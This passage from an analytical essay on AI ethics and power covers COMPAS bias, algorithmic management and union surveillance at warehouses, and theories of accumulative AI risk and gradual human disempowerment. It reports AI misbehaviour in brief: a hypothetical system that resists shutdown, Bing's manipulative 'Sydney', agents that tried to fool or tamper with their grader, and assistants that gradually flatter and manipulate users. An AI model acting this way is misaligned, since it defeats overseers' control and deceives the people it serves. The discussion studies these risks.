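The errors are also hard to correct. When a court wrongly releases a defendant, the developer can learn from the mistake if the defendant reoffends, but a defendant wrongly kept in prison cannot show that they would have stayed out of trouble. The data therefore contain more evidence of the mistake that favours white defendants than of the one that harms Black defendants.

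Mühlhoff's distinction suggests how fixing bias could help a company under criticism. If the developer equalized the errors, it could sell COMPAS to more courts as a fair product, and more defendants would depend on a formula that the company keeps secret. Finding out whether this happens would require looking at sales and contracts, not just error rates. Equalizing the errors would also keep some people out of prison, which matters to them whatever it does for the company. And if courts stopped using COMPAS, judges would still have to estimate risk, with prejudices that are harder to measure. In the *Manifesto for a Power-Aware Ethics of AI* (2025), which concludes the book, Mühlhoff wants ethicists to move beyond technical fixes and demand democratic regulation.

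### Five reports on one warehouse

Algorithmic management means using AI or other complex digital systems to manage workers. *Algorithmic management and psychosocial risks at work* (Bowdler, 2026) reports that it has spread rapidly from delivery and ride-hailing apps to logistics, retail and healthcare.

Cheon and Erickson (2025), in *Fulfillment of the Work Games*, interviewed 16 workers from 16 Amazon warehouses in 12 American states. Every item, shelf and staff badge has a barcode, and scanners record who handled what and when. Software turns these records into a rate, the number of tasks a worker completes per hour. In online forums, workers said that a newly hired picker, who fetches items from storage, had to complete more than 200 tasks an hour, and 420 in the busiest season. Workers who fall short can face discipline or dismissal.

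Suppose five specialists report on a warehouse that monitors its staff in this way and ranks them by work rate. The warehouse and the reports are invented, but many of the findings come from real Amazon sites in the United States, France and Italy.

The bias auditor compares the warnings that workers of different sex, age, ethnicity and health receive. One worker told Cheon and Erickson that large, awkward items deserved more credit, so a group that handles more of them could have unfairly low rates. The auditor also examines how the company scores absences. At an Italian warehouse, Amazon used the Bradford Factor, which is normally the number of absences squared, multiplied by the total days missed. One ten-day absence scores 10 (1² × 10) and ten one-day absences score 1,000 (10² × 10), so a worker with a recurring illness can score a hundred times as much as one who had a single operation.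 In Italy, the score prompted managers to talk to the worker. The auditor recommends giving extra credit for difficult items and exempting absences due to disability. If all groups then receive warnings equally often, the system passes the audit, even if the required rate leaves everyone afraid of dismissal.

The privacy officer asks whether the company collects or keeps more data than it needs. CNIL's *Employee monitoring* (2024) explains that the French data protection authority fined Amazon's logistics company in France €32 million in December 2023. The authority objected to three indicators, which recorded when a worker storing items scanned two of them less than 1.25 seconds apart, when a scanner was idle for one to ten minutes, and when it was idle for ten minutes or more. PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32M to €15M over warehouse monitoring* reports that France's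 highest administrative court ruled all three lawful in December 2025. The judges thought the first served to catch handling errors and did not force anyone to work at a given speed. But they agreed with the authority that Amazon had not justified keeping every detailed indicator for 31 days. The privacy officer therefore recommends deleting the details earlier and keeping weekly summaries.

The misinformation specialist checks whether what the company records and tells its staff is true. Workers told Cheon and Erickson that scanners sometimes logged them out without warning, and that a stopped conveyor belt could count against their productivity. One worker who trained colleagues had to enter a code by hand, or the system would show her doing nothing. Some workers started without knowing how Amazon measured their work. The specialist recommends telling all workers how they are measured and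 letting them dispute false records. This conflicts with the privacy officer's advice, because a worker may need last month's detailed scans to prove that a record is wrong. Only someone who reads both reports would notice the conflict, whether or not the system has shifted any power.

The labour economist measures output, pay and staff turnover, and may well approve of the system. UCLA Anderson Review describes an experiment with 50 workers at a warehouse in the network of the Chinese retailer Alibaba. Workers who believed an algorithm had set their workload thought it fairer than those who believed a manager had. The average gain in productivity was 15.6% after the researchers adjusted for workload and other differences. The sample was small, and receiving a list of tasks is different from being ranked under threat of dismissal. An economist could also study employers' power over wages,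 which is an established subject in economics, but a report on output and current pay would leave out bargaining power.

The security engineer looks for people who could see or change data without permission. CNIL found that several users at Amazon in France shared one account for the video surveillance software. The account had a weak password, and sharing it made it hard to trace who had viewed the footage. The engineer recommends individual accounts and tighter access. These measures protect workers from thieves and curious colleagues, but an authorized manager can still use the data as the company intends.

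### What happens when workers organize

The company could follow all this advice without anyone asking what workers can still achieve by quitting, striking or forming a union. In *Surveillance, Spacing, Screaming and Scabbing*, Reiber, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected 142 documents on union campaigns at Amazon, Starbucks and Boston University. They cite leaked documents from 2020 about a "heat map" that ranked stores at Whole Foods, Amazon's supermarket chain, by how likely their staff were to unionize. The map used data such as staff turnover, calls to human resources and safety violations. A privacy officer who checks how each employee's data is handled might find nothing wrong with the map, because it ranks stores and need not identify anyone.

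The effect on strikes may matter more. Reiber and colleagues describe how Amazon can send orders to other warehouses when workers walk out. Suppose a strike at one warehouse stops 60,000 orders and the company can move 80% of them, so only 12,000 are late. If that share stayed the same, workers would have to strike at five such warehouses at once to delay 60,000. In practice they might need fewer, because each closed site leaves less room for the diverted orders. None of the five specialists would have found this, because it results from the software that assigns orders, not the system that monitors workers. The company would also want such software to cope with storms and breakdowns, so its existence isn't evidence of hostility to unions.

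In other cases, the company has used the monitoring equipment itself. *Weaponizing the Workplace* (Wiggin, 2025) uses 42 interviews and court documents to study a union campaign at Amazon's warehouse in Bessemer, Alabama. According to Boguslaw's (2025) summary, Amazon sent anti-union messages through the devices that direct people's work. At compulsory meetings about the union, staff scanned workers to check their efficiency and disciplinary records. A misinformation specialist could check whether the messages were false, but even a true message can intimidate a worker who has just seen staff check their disciplinary record.

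In 2021, the Bessemer workers voted against the union by 1,798 to 738. Nobody knows how they would have voted without the devices. Monitoring does not make organizing impossible, since workers at Amazon's JFK8 warehouse in New York voted for a union the following year. They still had no contract when Reiber and colleagues wrote. The evidence is also one-sided, because Reiber and colleagues include labour organizers, chose campaigns where technology had played a significant role, and did not seek out the employers' statements.

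Three comparisons would help to establish whether workers in the invented warehouse had lost bargaining power:

| What workers might do | Evidence of a loss | Evidence against a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Quit | Nearby employers impose the same rates or can see the same records | People who leave find similar jobs as quickly as before |
| Organize | Union supporters receive more warnings or transfers than colleagues with similar rates | Managers treat both groups alike, and union membership holds up |
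| Strike | Strikes of the same size delay fewer orders than they used to | Delays are as long as before, and the company concedes as often |

Researchers would need data from before and after the system arrived, preferably from warehouses that adopted it at different times, because a local recession could also make workers afraid to quit. The same software may not have the same effect everywhere. *Between control and participation* (Krzywdzinski, 2024) reconstructs how managers, engineers, data scientists and workers negotiated over algorithmic management in logistics.

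Even clear evidence of a loss would not prove that the specialists had overlooked it. Someone would have to read their reports and instructions, and in at least one case these count against the critics. In February 2026, Italy's data protection authority inspected an Amazon warehouse at Passo Corese with about 1,822 employees. The resulting order, Garante's *Provvedimento del 24 febbraio 2026* (2026), quotes notes that managers had made about individual workers. In one, a manager described a worker as a committed union member whose behaviour needed monitoring. In another, a manager recorded that after a conversation "the strike-related events ceased". The authority ordered Amazon to stop using such notes at Passo Corese and its other Italian sites. Amazon said it was examining the order and that protecting employees' data was an absolute priority, according to The Star's *Italy watchdog bans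 Amazon logistics unit from using staff personal data* (2026).

Here a privacy authority found evidence about strikes and acted on it. Italy's privacy code forbids employers to collect information irrelevant to a worker's professional aptitude, a rule that comes from a 1970 law on workers' rights. The authority carried out the inspection with the national labour inspectorate (Il Sole 24 Ore, 2026). The authority did not investigate whether strikes had become less effective, and a few notes cannot show that. Several managers seem to have suspected people of using strikes as extra time off, which is a different motive from wanting to weaken a union.

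Mignucci (2025), in *Extraordinary Times, Extraordinary Measures*, explains that under American law routine electronic monitoring is not an unfair labour practice because it is not "out of the ordinary". Mignucci considers this a mistake, since such monitoring can deter workers from organizing at least as much as a manager who searches emails for signs of a union campaign, which the law has long treated as an unfair practice. Given the law's current view, even a labour lawyer might not count such monitoring as a labour harm. Privacy advocates have taken up the subject, though. *Who's Got the Power?*, a white paper by the American privacy organization EPIC and the National Institute for Workers' Rights, examines how employers use worker data against organizers.

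### A wrong dose and a stolen customer list

Reading the warehouse case in terms of power works because employers and workers have opposed interests in some of what the system does. It works much less well for a hospital accident. Suppose an AI system misplaces a decimal point and a patient receives ten times the correct dose. Waelen could reply that AI is becoming hard to avoid, which is a kind of systemic power over patients. But the same error could harm the hospital's owner. Investigators need to know why the decimal point moved and why no alarm sounded, and the remedy is probably a dosage limit and a second check. Power would become relevant if, say, the supplier's contract prevented hospitals from warning each other about errors, but nobody could infer that from the overdose.

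Suppose a petty criminal uses a chatbot to write a fraudulent email and steals a shop's customer list. This fits Waelen's account of privacy exactly, because the customers have lost control of their information. The thief may gain a little power over them for a while, but much of it is gone once the customers have cancelled their cards and changed their passwords. The shop needs better security regardless of one's views on domination.

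### Does power explain too much?

The two cases support the objection that almost any harm can count as a loss of power. If power includes every capacity, then injury, poverty and ignorance all reduce it, and saying that AI ethics is about power means little more than saying it is about harm.

Critics can avoid this by using the word more strictly, speaking of a shift only when they can name who gained power over whom. The overdose then doesn't count as a shift, the theft counts for a few days at most, and the diverted strike counts if delays have become shorter. The stricter use is a problem for Waelen, because some principles of AI ethics would no longer be about power, and the field would lose its common aim. It hardly affects critics of separate categories. Their argument requires only that one process contributes to several kinds of harm, and they can accept that many other harms have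 nothing to do with it.

A second complaint is that redescribing a harm predicts nothing. The Bessemer campaign shows why this is serious. During the campaign, Amazon sent workers messages and scanned them at meetings, but it also quickly made working conditions more humane, which Wiggin calls "algorithmic slack-cutting". Someone who already believes that the system exists to control workers can explain both the pressure and the relief, so neither is a strong test of that belief.

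Supporters can still make the theory testable by committing to predictions beforehand. They might predict that a company will relax its rates when a union campaign begins and tighten them afterwards, even if the number of orders stays the same. A company that cared only about output would have no reason to do this. They might also predict that fixing every problem in the five reports would leave strikes no more effective than before. If strikes then delayed more orders, or workers won more concessions, the separate specialists would have done better than their critics expected.

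The third objection is that treating these harms as questions of power could fail individual victims. At Passo Corese, managers' notes recorded one employee's bowel disease and the brain tumour of another employee's sister. Those employees had a complaint whether or not any union grew weaker, and it would be wrong to make them prove a shift in power first. Discrimination, false records and stolen data each have their own victims, standards of proof and remedies. A court can order a company to delete a note or pay compensation, but it can't easily restore one worker's share of the bargaining power that all the workers lost.

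This is a good reason to keep the categories in law. Kalluri's question can still be asked alongside them, and Waelen recommends analysing power partly because it can uncover problems that checklists of principles miss. In the warehouse, this could lead to remedies that workers hold as a group, such as a right to negotiate over required rates or to see how the company diverts orders during a strike. Workers might want those rights even if the monitoring were unbiased, private, accurate and secure.

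## Theories in which many small harms add up

In the warehouse example, a company could fix every problem that five specialists found, and its workers could still lose bargaining power. Some researchers apply similar reasoning to whole societies. They think AI harms that look manageable one at a time could together cause a collapse, or leave people with almost no influence over the institutions they depend on. If they are right, anyone who assesses each harm separately could miss a catastrophe as it builds.

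### Decisive and accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an irreversible decline. A decisive risk involves a sudden, huge event, usually caused by a superintelligent system. In the best-known example, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a system told to make as many paperclips as possible acquires ever more resources, prevents people from switching it off, and eventually turns even their bodies into paperclips. An accumulative risk involves smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, where each emission makes very little difference but the total could change the climate permanently.

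People who work on AI often treat social harms and existential risks as separate subjects. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told CNN in 2023 that his worries differed from those of the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru, which he did not consider "existentially serious". Kasirzadeh rejects this separation because social harms may be the early stages of an existential catastrophe. She describes a "risk fragmentation problem", in which separate frameworks for social, catastrophic and existential risks leave gaps where dangers can build up unnoticed. This is a form of the concealment claim, though she is mainly concerned with gaps between present harms and future catastrophes, and less with gaps between headings such as privacy and labour.

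Her argument uses systems analysis, which studies how the parts of a system affect one another. A disaster begins with a perturbation, such as a bug in one AI model. The effects spread to whatever depends on that model. They cascade if other systems build on its errors, or if one part's failure overloads the next, as can happen in a power grid. Eventually the system may cross a threshold where a small extra disturbance changes it abruptly, like a glass that shatters under rising pressure.

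Kasirzadeh looks for small harms that add up in the economy, politics and the military. AI could replace routine office work while most of the gains go to people who can afford to adapt, which would widen inequality. A government might respond to protests against AI surveillance with more surveillance, weakening democratic institutions each time. Military uses of AI affect relations between rival countries and influence which technologies get developed. These processes are connected because governments fund and regulate AI companies, and economic upheaval has political effects.

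Whether small harms accumulate depends on how fast a society repairs them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a society can at first absorb a shock of up to 100 units. AI disruptions reduce that capacity by 8 units a year, and repairs restore 5. After 20 years the society can absorb only 40 units, so a shock of 50, which it could have survived at first, would break it. If repairs restored 8 units a year, the capacity would still be 100. Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries but assumes a downward trend overall. She does not specify where the thresholds lie, and recommends simulations and a search for early warning signs.

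### The perfect storm of 2040

Kasirzadeh's main illustration is a thought experiment called "the perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilization, and rights infringement. In the scenario, all five have become serious by 2040, and a cyberattack then brings them together. Kasirzadeh offers evidence for some links in this chain and assumes others.

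In Kasirzadeh's scenario, manipulation through fake videos and AI assistants that spread personalized propaganda eventually makes rational public debate almost impossible. Convincing fakes already exist, and Kasirzadeh notes that no method can reliably detect all of them. But the breakdown of debate is an assumption. People might limit the damage by trusting only sources they know, although she also expects fakes that imitate friends and colleagues.

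The insecurity in the scenario includes hacked household devices, attacks on infrastructure and biological weapons. For the weapons, Kasirzadeh cites a 2022 study in which the company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals examined whether machine learning could help design poisons similar to the nerve agent VX. The study is a real warning about toxic chemicals, but it can't show that private laboratories with little expertise could develop more infectious germs, as they do in the scenario.

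The evidence is strongest for surveillance. A phone-hacking campaign in Greece targeted opposition politicians, and Poland used the Pegasus spyware against civil society groups. Kasirzadeh also cites a 2024 study that found more self-censorship where governments had introduced AI surveillance. This correlation doesn't prove that surveillance caused the self-censorship, since governments that monitor people may also punish dissent in other ways. Phone hacking doesn't require AI, but the Greek and Polish cases show that elected governments will spy on their critics, and AI could make it cheaper to analyse what they collect.

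The economic figures are all assumptions. In the scenario, by 2040 automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. A universal basic income has fallen short because companies resisted the taxes to pay for it, and the world economy has split into American and Chinese blocs. Only the instability of automated trading has a clear precedent, in the "flash crashes" that have already hit financial markets.

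Rights infringement adds little to the other four because it consists mostly of lost privacy, self-censorship and discriminatory profiling, which largely result from surveillance. Treating it as a separate source of weakness would count some of the same harm twice.

The final sequence has the least evidence. In it, an AI-driven cyberattack disables power grids on three continents, markets crash, riots break out, and distrust keeps governments from coordinating a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilization may never recover. If each of these six steps (attack, crash, unrest, failed coordination, war, permanent collapse) had a 50% chance of happening given the steps before it, the chance of the whole sequence would be 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%. That would be alarmingly high for a catastrophe of this size, and other sequences could also end in collapse. But the thought experiment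 only illustrates a mechanism and is not evidence that each step is as likely as 50%.

To the objection that earlier civilizations collapsed without ending humanity, Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread around the world, but most economies recovered, so it does little to show that the damage would be permanent.

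The scenario only partly supports the idea of a hidden shift in power. Surveillance and extreme wealth concentrate power before the attack, but the collapse might leave governments and technology companies as helpless as everyone else.

### When institutions stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a future in which the economy may grow and governments may run smoothly while people gradually lose influence over both. This could happen without any AI system seeking power.

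Kulveit and colleagues ask why institutions have served people fairly well so far. Part of the reason is that people deliberately influence institutions by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The researchers think it matters more that institutions have needed people. Companies need workers and customers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need someone to believe and repeat them, so an institution that ruins the people it depends on also harms itself. If AI could do what those people do more cheaply or better, this protection would weaken.

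In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of economic output, and around 60% of output has gone to labour for over a century. People can buy what they want largely because they earn wages. If AI replaced most of their work, they would lose that income and the ability to strike. Competition would speed up the change, because a company that had people check every decision could fall behind one that didn't. Workers and employers would also have less reason to invest in skills that AI might soon make worthless, which would make people easier to replace.

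The account of culture borrows from the theory of evolution. Customs and beliefs spread from person to person, and those that badly harmed a community tended to disappear when the community failed. Harmful ideologies still spread, but their need for living followers limited the damage. AI systems that write, recommend and discuss could keep an idea circulating without living followers. Kulveit and colleagues cite "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes manipulative personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023, as an early example. News stories and posts about Sydney entered the training data of later models, and models from other companies now easily slip into similar behaviour. But so far people have done much of the spreading by sharing and writing about their conversations.

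States have depended on citizens for money, administration and defence. Even a dictator needs soldiers, who may refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future AI-powered state to a rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue. Because such a government needs little tax from its citizens, it can ignore them and buy the loyalty of elites and the army. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies might do the same. The comparison gives the theory some historical support, but Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so strong institutions may survive a change in the state's source of income.

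Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may become richer than they are now while their share of influence shrinks, and good economic figures could hide this change. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure basic needs, for example because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in extinction.

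### How a loss in one place spreads

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that healthy institutions will correct unhealthy ones. If wages fall, for example, the state can redistribute the profits from AI, but they argue that this would shift the burden onto the state, which AI is weakening too.

Suppose a household earns $60,000 a year. AI reduces its wages to $10,000, and the government replaces the lost $50,000 using taxes on AI companies. The household's total income is unchanged, but five-sixths of it now comes from a government that hardly needs the household's taxes. Some influence has therefore shifted from the household to the state. A labour ministry that monitored only incomes would miss this shift and report that the policy had worked.

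The same links between institutions can also spread harm. The tobacco industry spent decades using its money to influence governments and public attitudes. A company that profits from replacing workers with AI could likewise lobby for weaker rules and promote the idea that replacement is progress, then use its extra profits to do more of both. If people looked to the state for protection against manipulative AI content, officials would gain more say over what everyone reads. Stronger democratic control over the state would help in some ways, but it would also make the state more vulnerable to AI's influence on public opinion.

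Kulveit's *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* describes how people respond to this argument in conversation. When told that workers might lose economic power, people said that the state could redistribute income. When Kulveit pointed out that the state might also become less responsive, they appealed to culture or democratic institutions, and some then returned to economic solutions. Each answer was reasonable, but together they depended on some other institution always remaining healthy. Kulveit found this pattern especially common among specialists in one domain, who build their models on the assumption that the other domains keep working.

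This is close to direct testimony that separate categories can hide structural change, since the specialists had overlooked a cause that their fields shared. But the evidence is anecdotal. Kulveit calls the post subjective, and it reports the views of people Kulveit wanted to persuade. Those who changed the subject may have been avoiding an uncomfortable thought, as Kulveit suspects, or they may have found the argument weak.

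Analysts can miss the connections between harms even when they give gradual loss of control its own heading. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) defines it much as Kasirzadeh defines accumulative risk, and describes it as non-linear and involving many agents. But its flowchart shows a simpler chain, in which capable AI comes into wide use, people lose their jobs, and they can no longer afford to live. The paper therefore recommends making sure people's needs are met. That could prevent poverty but leave people as dependent on the state as the household in the example.

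### Would the owners lose power too?

Tom Davidson, another researcher on AI risk, responded to the paper in rough notes titled *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. Davidson accepts that wages may disappear but points out that people will still own companies, land and machines. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to human owners. If they earn wages, competition between easily copied systems could push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, and governments could tax whatever was left. People with money would also continue to decide which culture sells.

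The argument about the state has a similar problem. Ordinary citizens could lose influence, but presidents and chief executives would still hold formal power and could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose it. Davidson concludes that gradual disempowerment is convincing only in versions where AI does not serve its users' interests or a few people end up with most of the power. Davidson guesses that a scenario where everyone loses power despite technically aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

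This objection barely weakens the case against separate categories. If Davidson is right, most people lose power and a small number of owners and officials gain it, without anyone having to stage a coup. A privacy office or a labour ministry could miss this shift just as easily. The objection matters more for the choice of remedy, since the few who held power would have the means and a motive to resist reform.

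Owning property has not always been enough to keep power. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Property rights also depend on a state willing to enforce them. People can also keep formal authority after losing real power. British officials collect taxes in the king's name, but the king doesn't decide how to spend them. These examples weaken Davidson's case but don't refute it. The aristocrats lost power to other people rather than to machines. The English kings' loss of power was also visible, since Parliament fought and executed one king and a later one had to flee.

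Davidson also asks why people couldn't deal with the problem as it emerged, with better evidence and help from powerful AI. A slow change leaves time to respond, whereas the danger of a coup may become obvious only when it is too late to act. Kulveit answers that companies and governments will build those powerful systems, and that weaker AI will have changed both by then. Someone who expects a personally loyal superhuman adviser assumes that individuals have somehow gained power that large organizations now hold.

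The disagreement is largely about whether people would lose the means to act before they saw the need. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes losing influence from losing the ability to regain it. It proposes a scale of human agency from 0 (no meaningful influence) to 1 (strong influence), where a low score describes only one moment. On this view, disempowerment becomes permanent only if people also lose every realistic way of restoring their influence, so dependence on AI is not enough by itself. The scale is shorthand rather than a measurement, and it doesn't specify how influence is divided among people, so rule by a few owners could get the same score as a loss that everyone shares.

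In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects on more sociological grounds that the theories of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit's group include only feedback that makes things worse. Hardly anyone in their scenarios organizes effective opposition, although new technology has often provoked it. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would be uniform across the world, because the European Union, with its tradition of social security and workers' rights, may absorb job losses better than the United States.

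The criticism is fair to the perfect storm scenario, in which protests and riots appear only as further damage. It is less fair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss resistance. They expect police and armies equipped with AI to predict and stop unrest, and they warn that countries that limit AI to protect their citizens may fall behind those that don't. The historical cases are inconclusive, since Jedlička acknowledges that the direct impact of the machine-breakers was often short-lived. Jedlička also doesn't expect resistance to make the future safe, because people who depend on the AI industry could come into conflict with those it has displaced, perhaps before AI itself caused any catastrophe.

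### Models and measures

Some researchers have tried to put these ideas into mathematics. *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025) defines human economic power as the share of all labour income that goes to people:

P = (human wage × human labour) / (human wage × human labour + AI wage × AI labour)

As AI does more of the work, P falls from 1 towards 0. The formula leaves out income from property, an omission Davidson criticizes, so a billionaire who lives on dividends has no power by this measure. P can also stay fairly high when workers' earnings collapse. If people do 10% of the work at a fifth of their former wage, and AI does the other 90% at a hundredth of it, P is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.009), or about 69%, although people earn only 2% of what they used to earn from work.

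In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) ask whether depending on people could lead AI systems to help them. In their model, families of AI systems multiply as people deploy them and compete for computing power. A self-directed copy uses all its resources to multiply, while an aligned copy multiplies more slowly because it uses some of its resources to help people. Helping humanity in general gives a family no advantage over its rivals, because its rivals also benefit from a thriving human population.

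Copies in a family share software and hardware, so they tend to fail together. OpenAI, for instance, reported running about 10,000 agents at once on a single mathematical problem in September 2026. If people restore helpful copies first after a failure, being helpful can give copies an advantage by acting as insurance against these shared failures.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, self-directed copies triple and aligned copies double in a normal generation. One generation in five has a shared failure, after which people restore all the aligned copies but only a tenth of the others. In the long run, a wholly self-directed family multiplies by 3^0.8 × 0.1^0.2, or about 1.52, per generation. A wholly aligned family multiplies by 1.74 and a half-and-half family by 1.85, so the mixed family grows fastest. If self-directed copies can restore themselves well enough for 60% to survive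 a failure, their family multiplies by 2.17 and the mixed one by only 1.99, so helping people no longer gives a family an advantage.

Lo and Zhao make Kulveit's argument more precise. Dependence protects people only if they can tell which systems help them and reward those systems in particular. That takes effort, and because everyone shares the benefit, each person is tempted to leave it to others. Even when some helpfulness survives, it may be too little to prevent human decline. Strict control doesn't solve the problem if inspectors make mistakes, because harsh penalties can favour systems that only look helpful. Lo and Zhao cite an evaluation at OpenAI in 2026 in which about 1,200 AI agents spent much of their effort trying to understand, fool or tamper with the system that graded them.

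In Lo and Zhao's model, a shrinking human population also weakens AI systems that can't restore themselves, and such systems can't drive people to extinction. All the model's results follow from its assumptions, including that self-directed AI harms people. They show that the argument is coherent, but not how close the world is to any of the thresholds.

Disempowerment is hard to measure in practice. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of economic output separately from labour and capital, the proportion of major company decisions that AI makes, how much popular content people create themselves, and how complicated laws have become. They also suggest watching for AI in activities that turn one kind of power into another, such as lobbying. Some of these measures would be ambiguous. Laws can become complicated for reasons unrelated to AI, and a manager who approves an AI recommendation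 without reading it would probably be recorded as the person who decided.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks in real conversations for signs that people who use AI assistants become less able to act on their own values, which the paper calls situational disempowerment. It also suggests how this could affect society through economic competition. Before AI replaces workers entirely, people who work with AI will compete against people who don't. If the teams with AI are more efficient but their work reflects human values less well, competition will spread that kind of work. This last step is a conjecture, and studying conversations alone can't confirm it, because researchers would also need to know which teams won business and why.

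### Trajectory neglect

Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group focus mainly on whole societies. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) applies the idea of accumulation to everyday use. In one example, a person keeps asking an assistant whether a quarrel proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic and breaks no rule. Over many sessions, though, the assistant may learn which explanations the person accepts and offer more of them, until other views become harder to consider. Li and colleagues present this as a possibility, not as something that happens with every assistant.

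They call the resulting oversight trajectory neglect. It means underestimating harms that depend on a history of use because safety assessments concentrate on vivid catastrophes, single outputs or identifiable incidents. Li and colleagues give three reasons why slow harms are hard to see:

- **Salience.** An engineered epidemic is easy to picture, and an investigator can copy and inspect a dangerous answer. A gradual loss of independent judgement leaves no comparable record.
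- **Attribution.** If someone becomes more isolated while using an assistant, the assistant may have contributed to the isolation, or the person may have turned to it because they were already lonely. Both may be true.
- **Measurement.** Researchers have to choose an outcome, a starting point and a period of time, and averages can hide the people who suffer. If 900 users each gain one point on a scale of well-being and 100 users each lose nine, the average change is zero.

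Evidence from social media is suggestive. In one study that Li and colleagues cite, people who received positive feedback for expressing moral outrage became more likely to express it again. Another found that social media use was associated with higher momentary well-being for some adolescents, lower well-being for others, and little or no difference for the rest. Assistants might have stronger effects because they can write a new reply for each user and may remember earlier sessions. Li and colleagues call this a hypothesis about design, and say the comparison with social media can only indicate what to look for.

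These theories also do not rank slow harms above existential threats or treat every change in a user as damage, since good advice is supposed to change people. Studies have found that AI companions made people less lonely for a while. Effects can also fade. Suppose each conversation moves a user's opinion by 0.2 points on a 100-point scale. If nothing wears off, 100 conversations move it by 20 points. If half the accumulated shift wears off before each new conversation, the total never exceeds 0.4 points.

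Trajectory neglect overlaps with the concealment claim but would need a different remedy. Li and colleagues describe a chain across categories, in which an assistant that flatters users may gain their trust, learn more about them, and so become better able to manipulate them. Someone would have to read findings on sycophancy, privacy and manipulation together to notice this chain. But an office that tested only single answers could also miss a slow harm that falls entirely within its own category. Combining its results with those of other offices wouldn't help, because none of them would have followed users for long enough.

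Governments may neglect slow changes for similar reasons. In *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, Sahoo (2026) imagines a future in which politicians rush to help whenever an industry visibly collapses, while people's role in the wider economy shrinks without any crisis to attract attention. Politicians are left to approve what AI systems recommend. This is a plausible account of how relative disempowerment could escape notice. However, it is a scenario about the 2040s, and Sahoo's confidence that the economy, politics and culture would all decline together goes well beyond the evidence.

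### What would count against each account

The three main accounts differ in what builds up and where it leads, so different observations would count against them.

| Account | What adds up | End state | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulative risk (Kasirzadeh) | Disruptions that reduce society's ability to absorb shocks | Collapse after a triggering event | Countries with more AI disruption recover from blackouts, market crashes and similar shocks as fast as before |
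| Gradual disempowerment (Kulveit and colleagues) | Tasks and decisions that pass from people to AI | Lost influence, with or without prosperity | Governments and companies that no longer need people's work or taxes remain as responsive to them |
| Trajectory neglect (Li and colleagues) | Effects of repeated use on people and institutions | No single end state; the harm has to be specified | Tests of single answers predict the effects of long-term use as well as long-term studies do |

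The test for trajectory neglect is the most practical, because researchers can recruit users now and follow them for a year. Testing Kasirzadeh's account requires comparable shocks in countries that differ in their use of AI, and such shocks are rare. The test for gradual disempowerment is further off, since no government yet gets most of its revenue from taxing AI. For now, oil states are the closest substitute, though they vary a good deal. A few calm years would not refute either of the larger theories, because under both, harm can build up before anyone notices. Their supporters should therefore specify how long they expect that buildup to take.

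Collapse and lost influence may also call for opposite measures. To make a power grid more resilient, a government might let AI monitor it and respond to attacks faster than any human operator could. This would make the perfect storm less likely but would also transfer decisions from people to AI, which is what Kulveit and colleagues fear. An official who filed both dangers under "gradual risks" and measured only resilience might report progress on both, even if citizens were losing their say in how their society was run.

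## Evidence for and against a single shift in power

People who already believe that AI is causing one large shift in power can find signs of it in almost any week's news. A fairer test is to work out beforehand how a single shift would look different from several unrelated changes happening at the same time.

### Three predictions

If a single process is shifting power, three things should follow that separate causes would not normally produce:

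1. The same companies, governments or people gain in several fields.
2. The gains rise and fall together over time.
3. When something blocks a gain in one field, the same actors gain more in another.

Large companies complicate the test for overlap, because they tend to do well in many markets for unrelated reasons. Suppose a company has a 60% chance of gaining ground in any one field, and its results in five fields are independent. Its chance of gaining in all five is about 8% (0.6⁵). With five such companies, independent of one another, the chance that at least one gains in all five fields is about 33%, and the chance that at least two do is about 5%. One company gaining in every field is therefore weak evidence of a shared shift, and two or three doing so would be much stronger.

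Timing is harder to test. If a shared process accounts for half the variation in every indicator of power, any two indicators have a correlation of 0.5, compared with zero if their causes are separate. Analysts have to compare changes rather than totals, because any two things that grow steadily will seem connected. They also need many observations. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so yearly figures from 2022 to 2025 give only three changes. With three changes, a correlation has to exceed 0.997 to pass the usual 5% significance test. With 16 quarterly changes, about 0.5 is enough.

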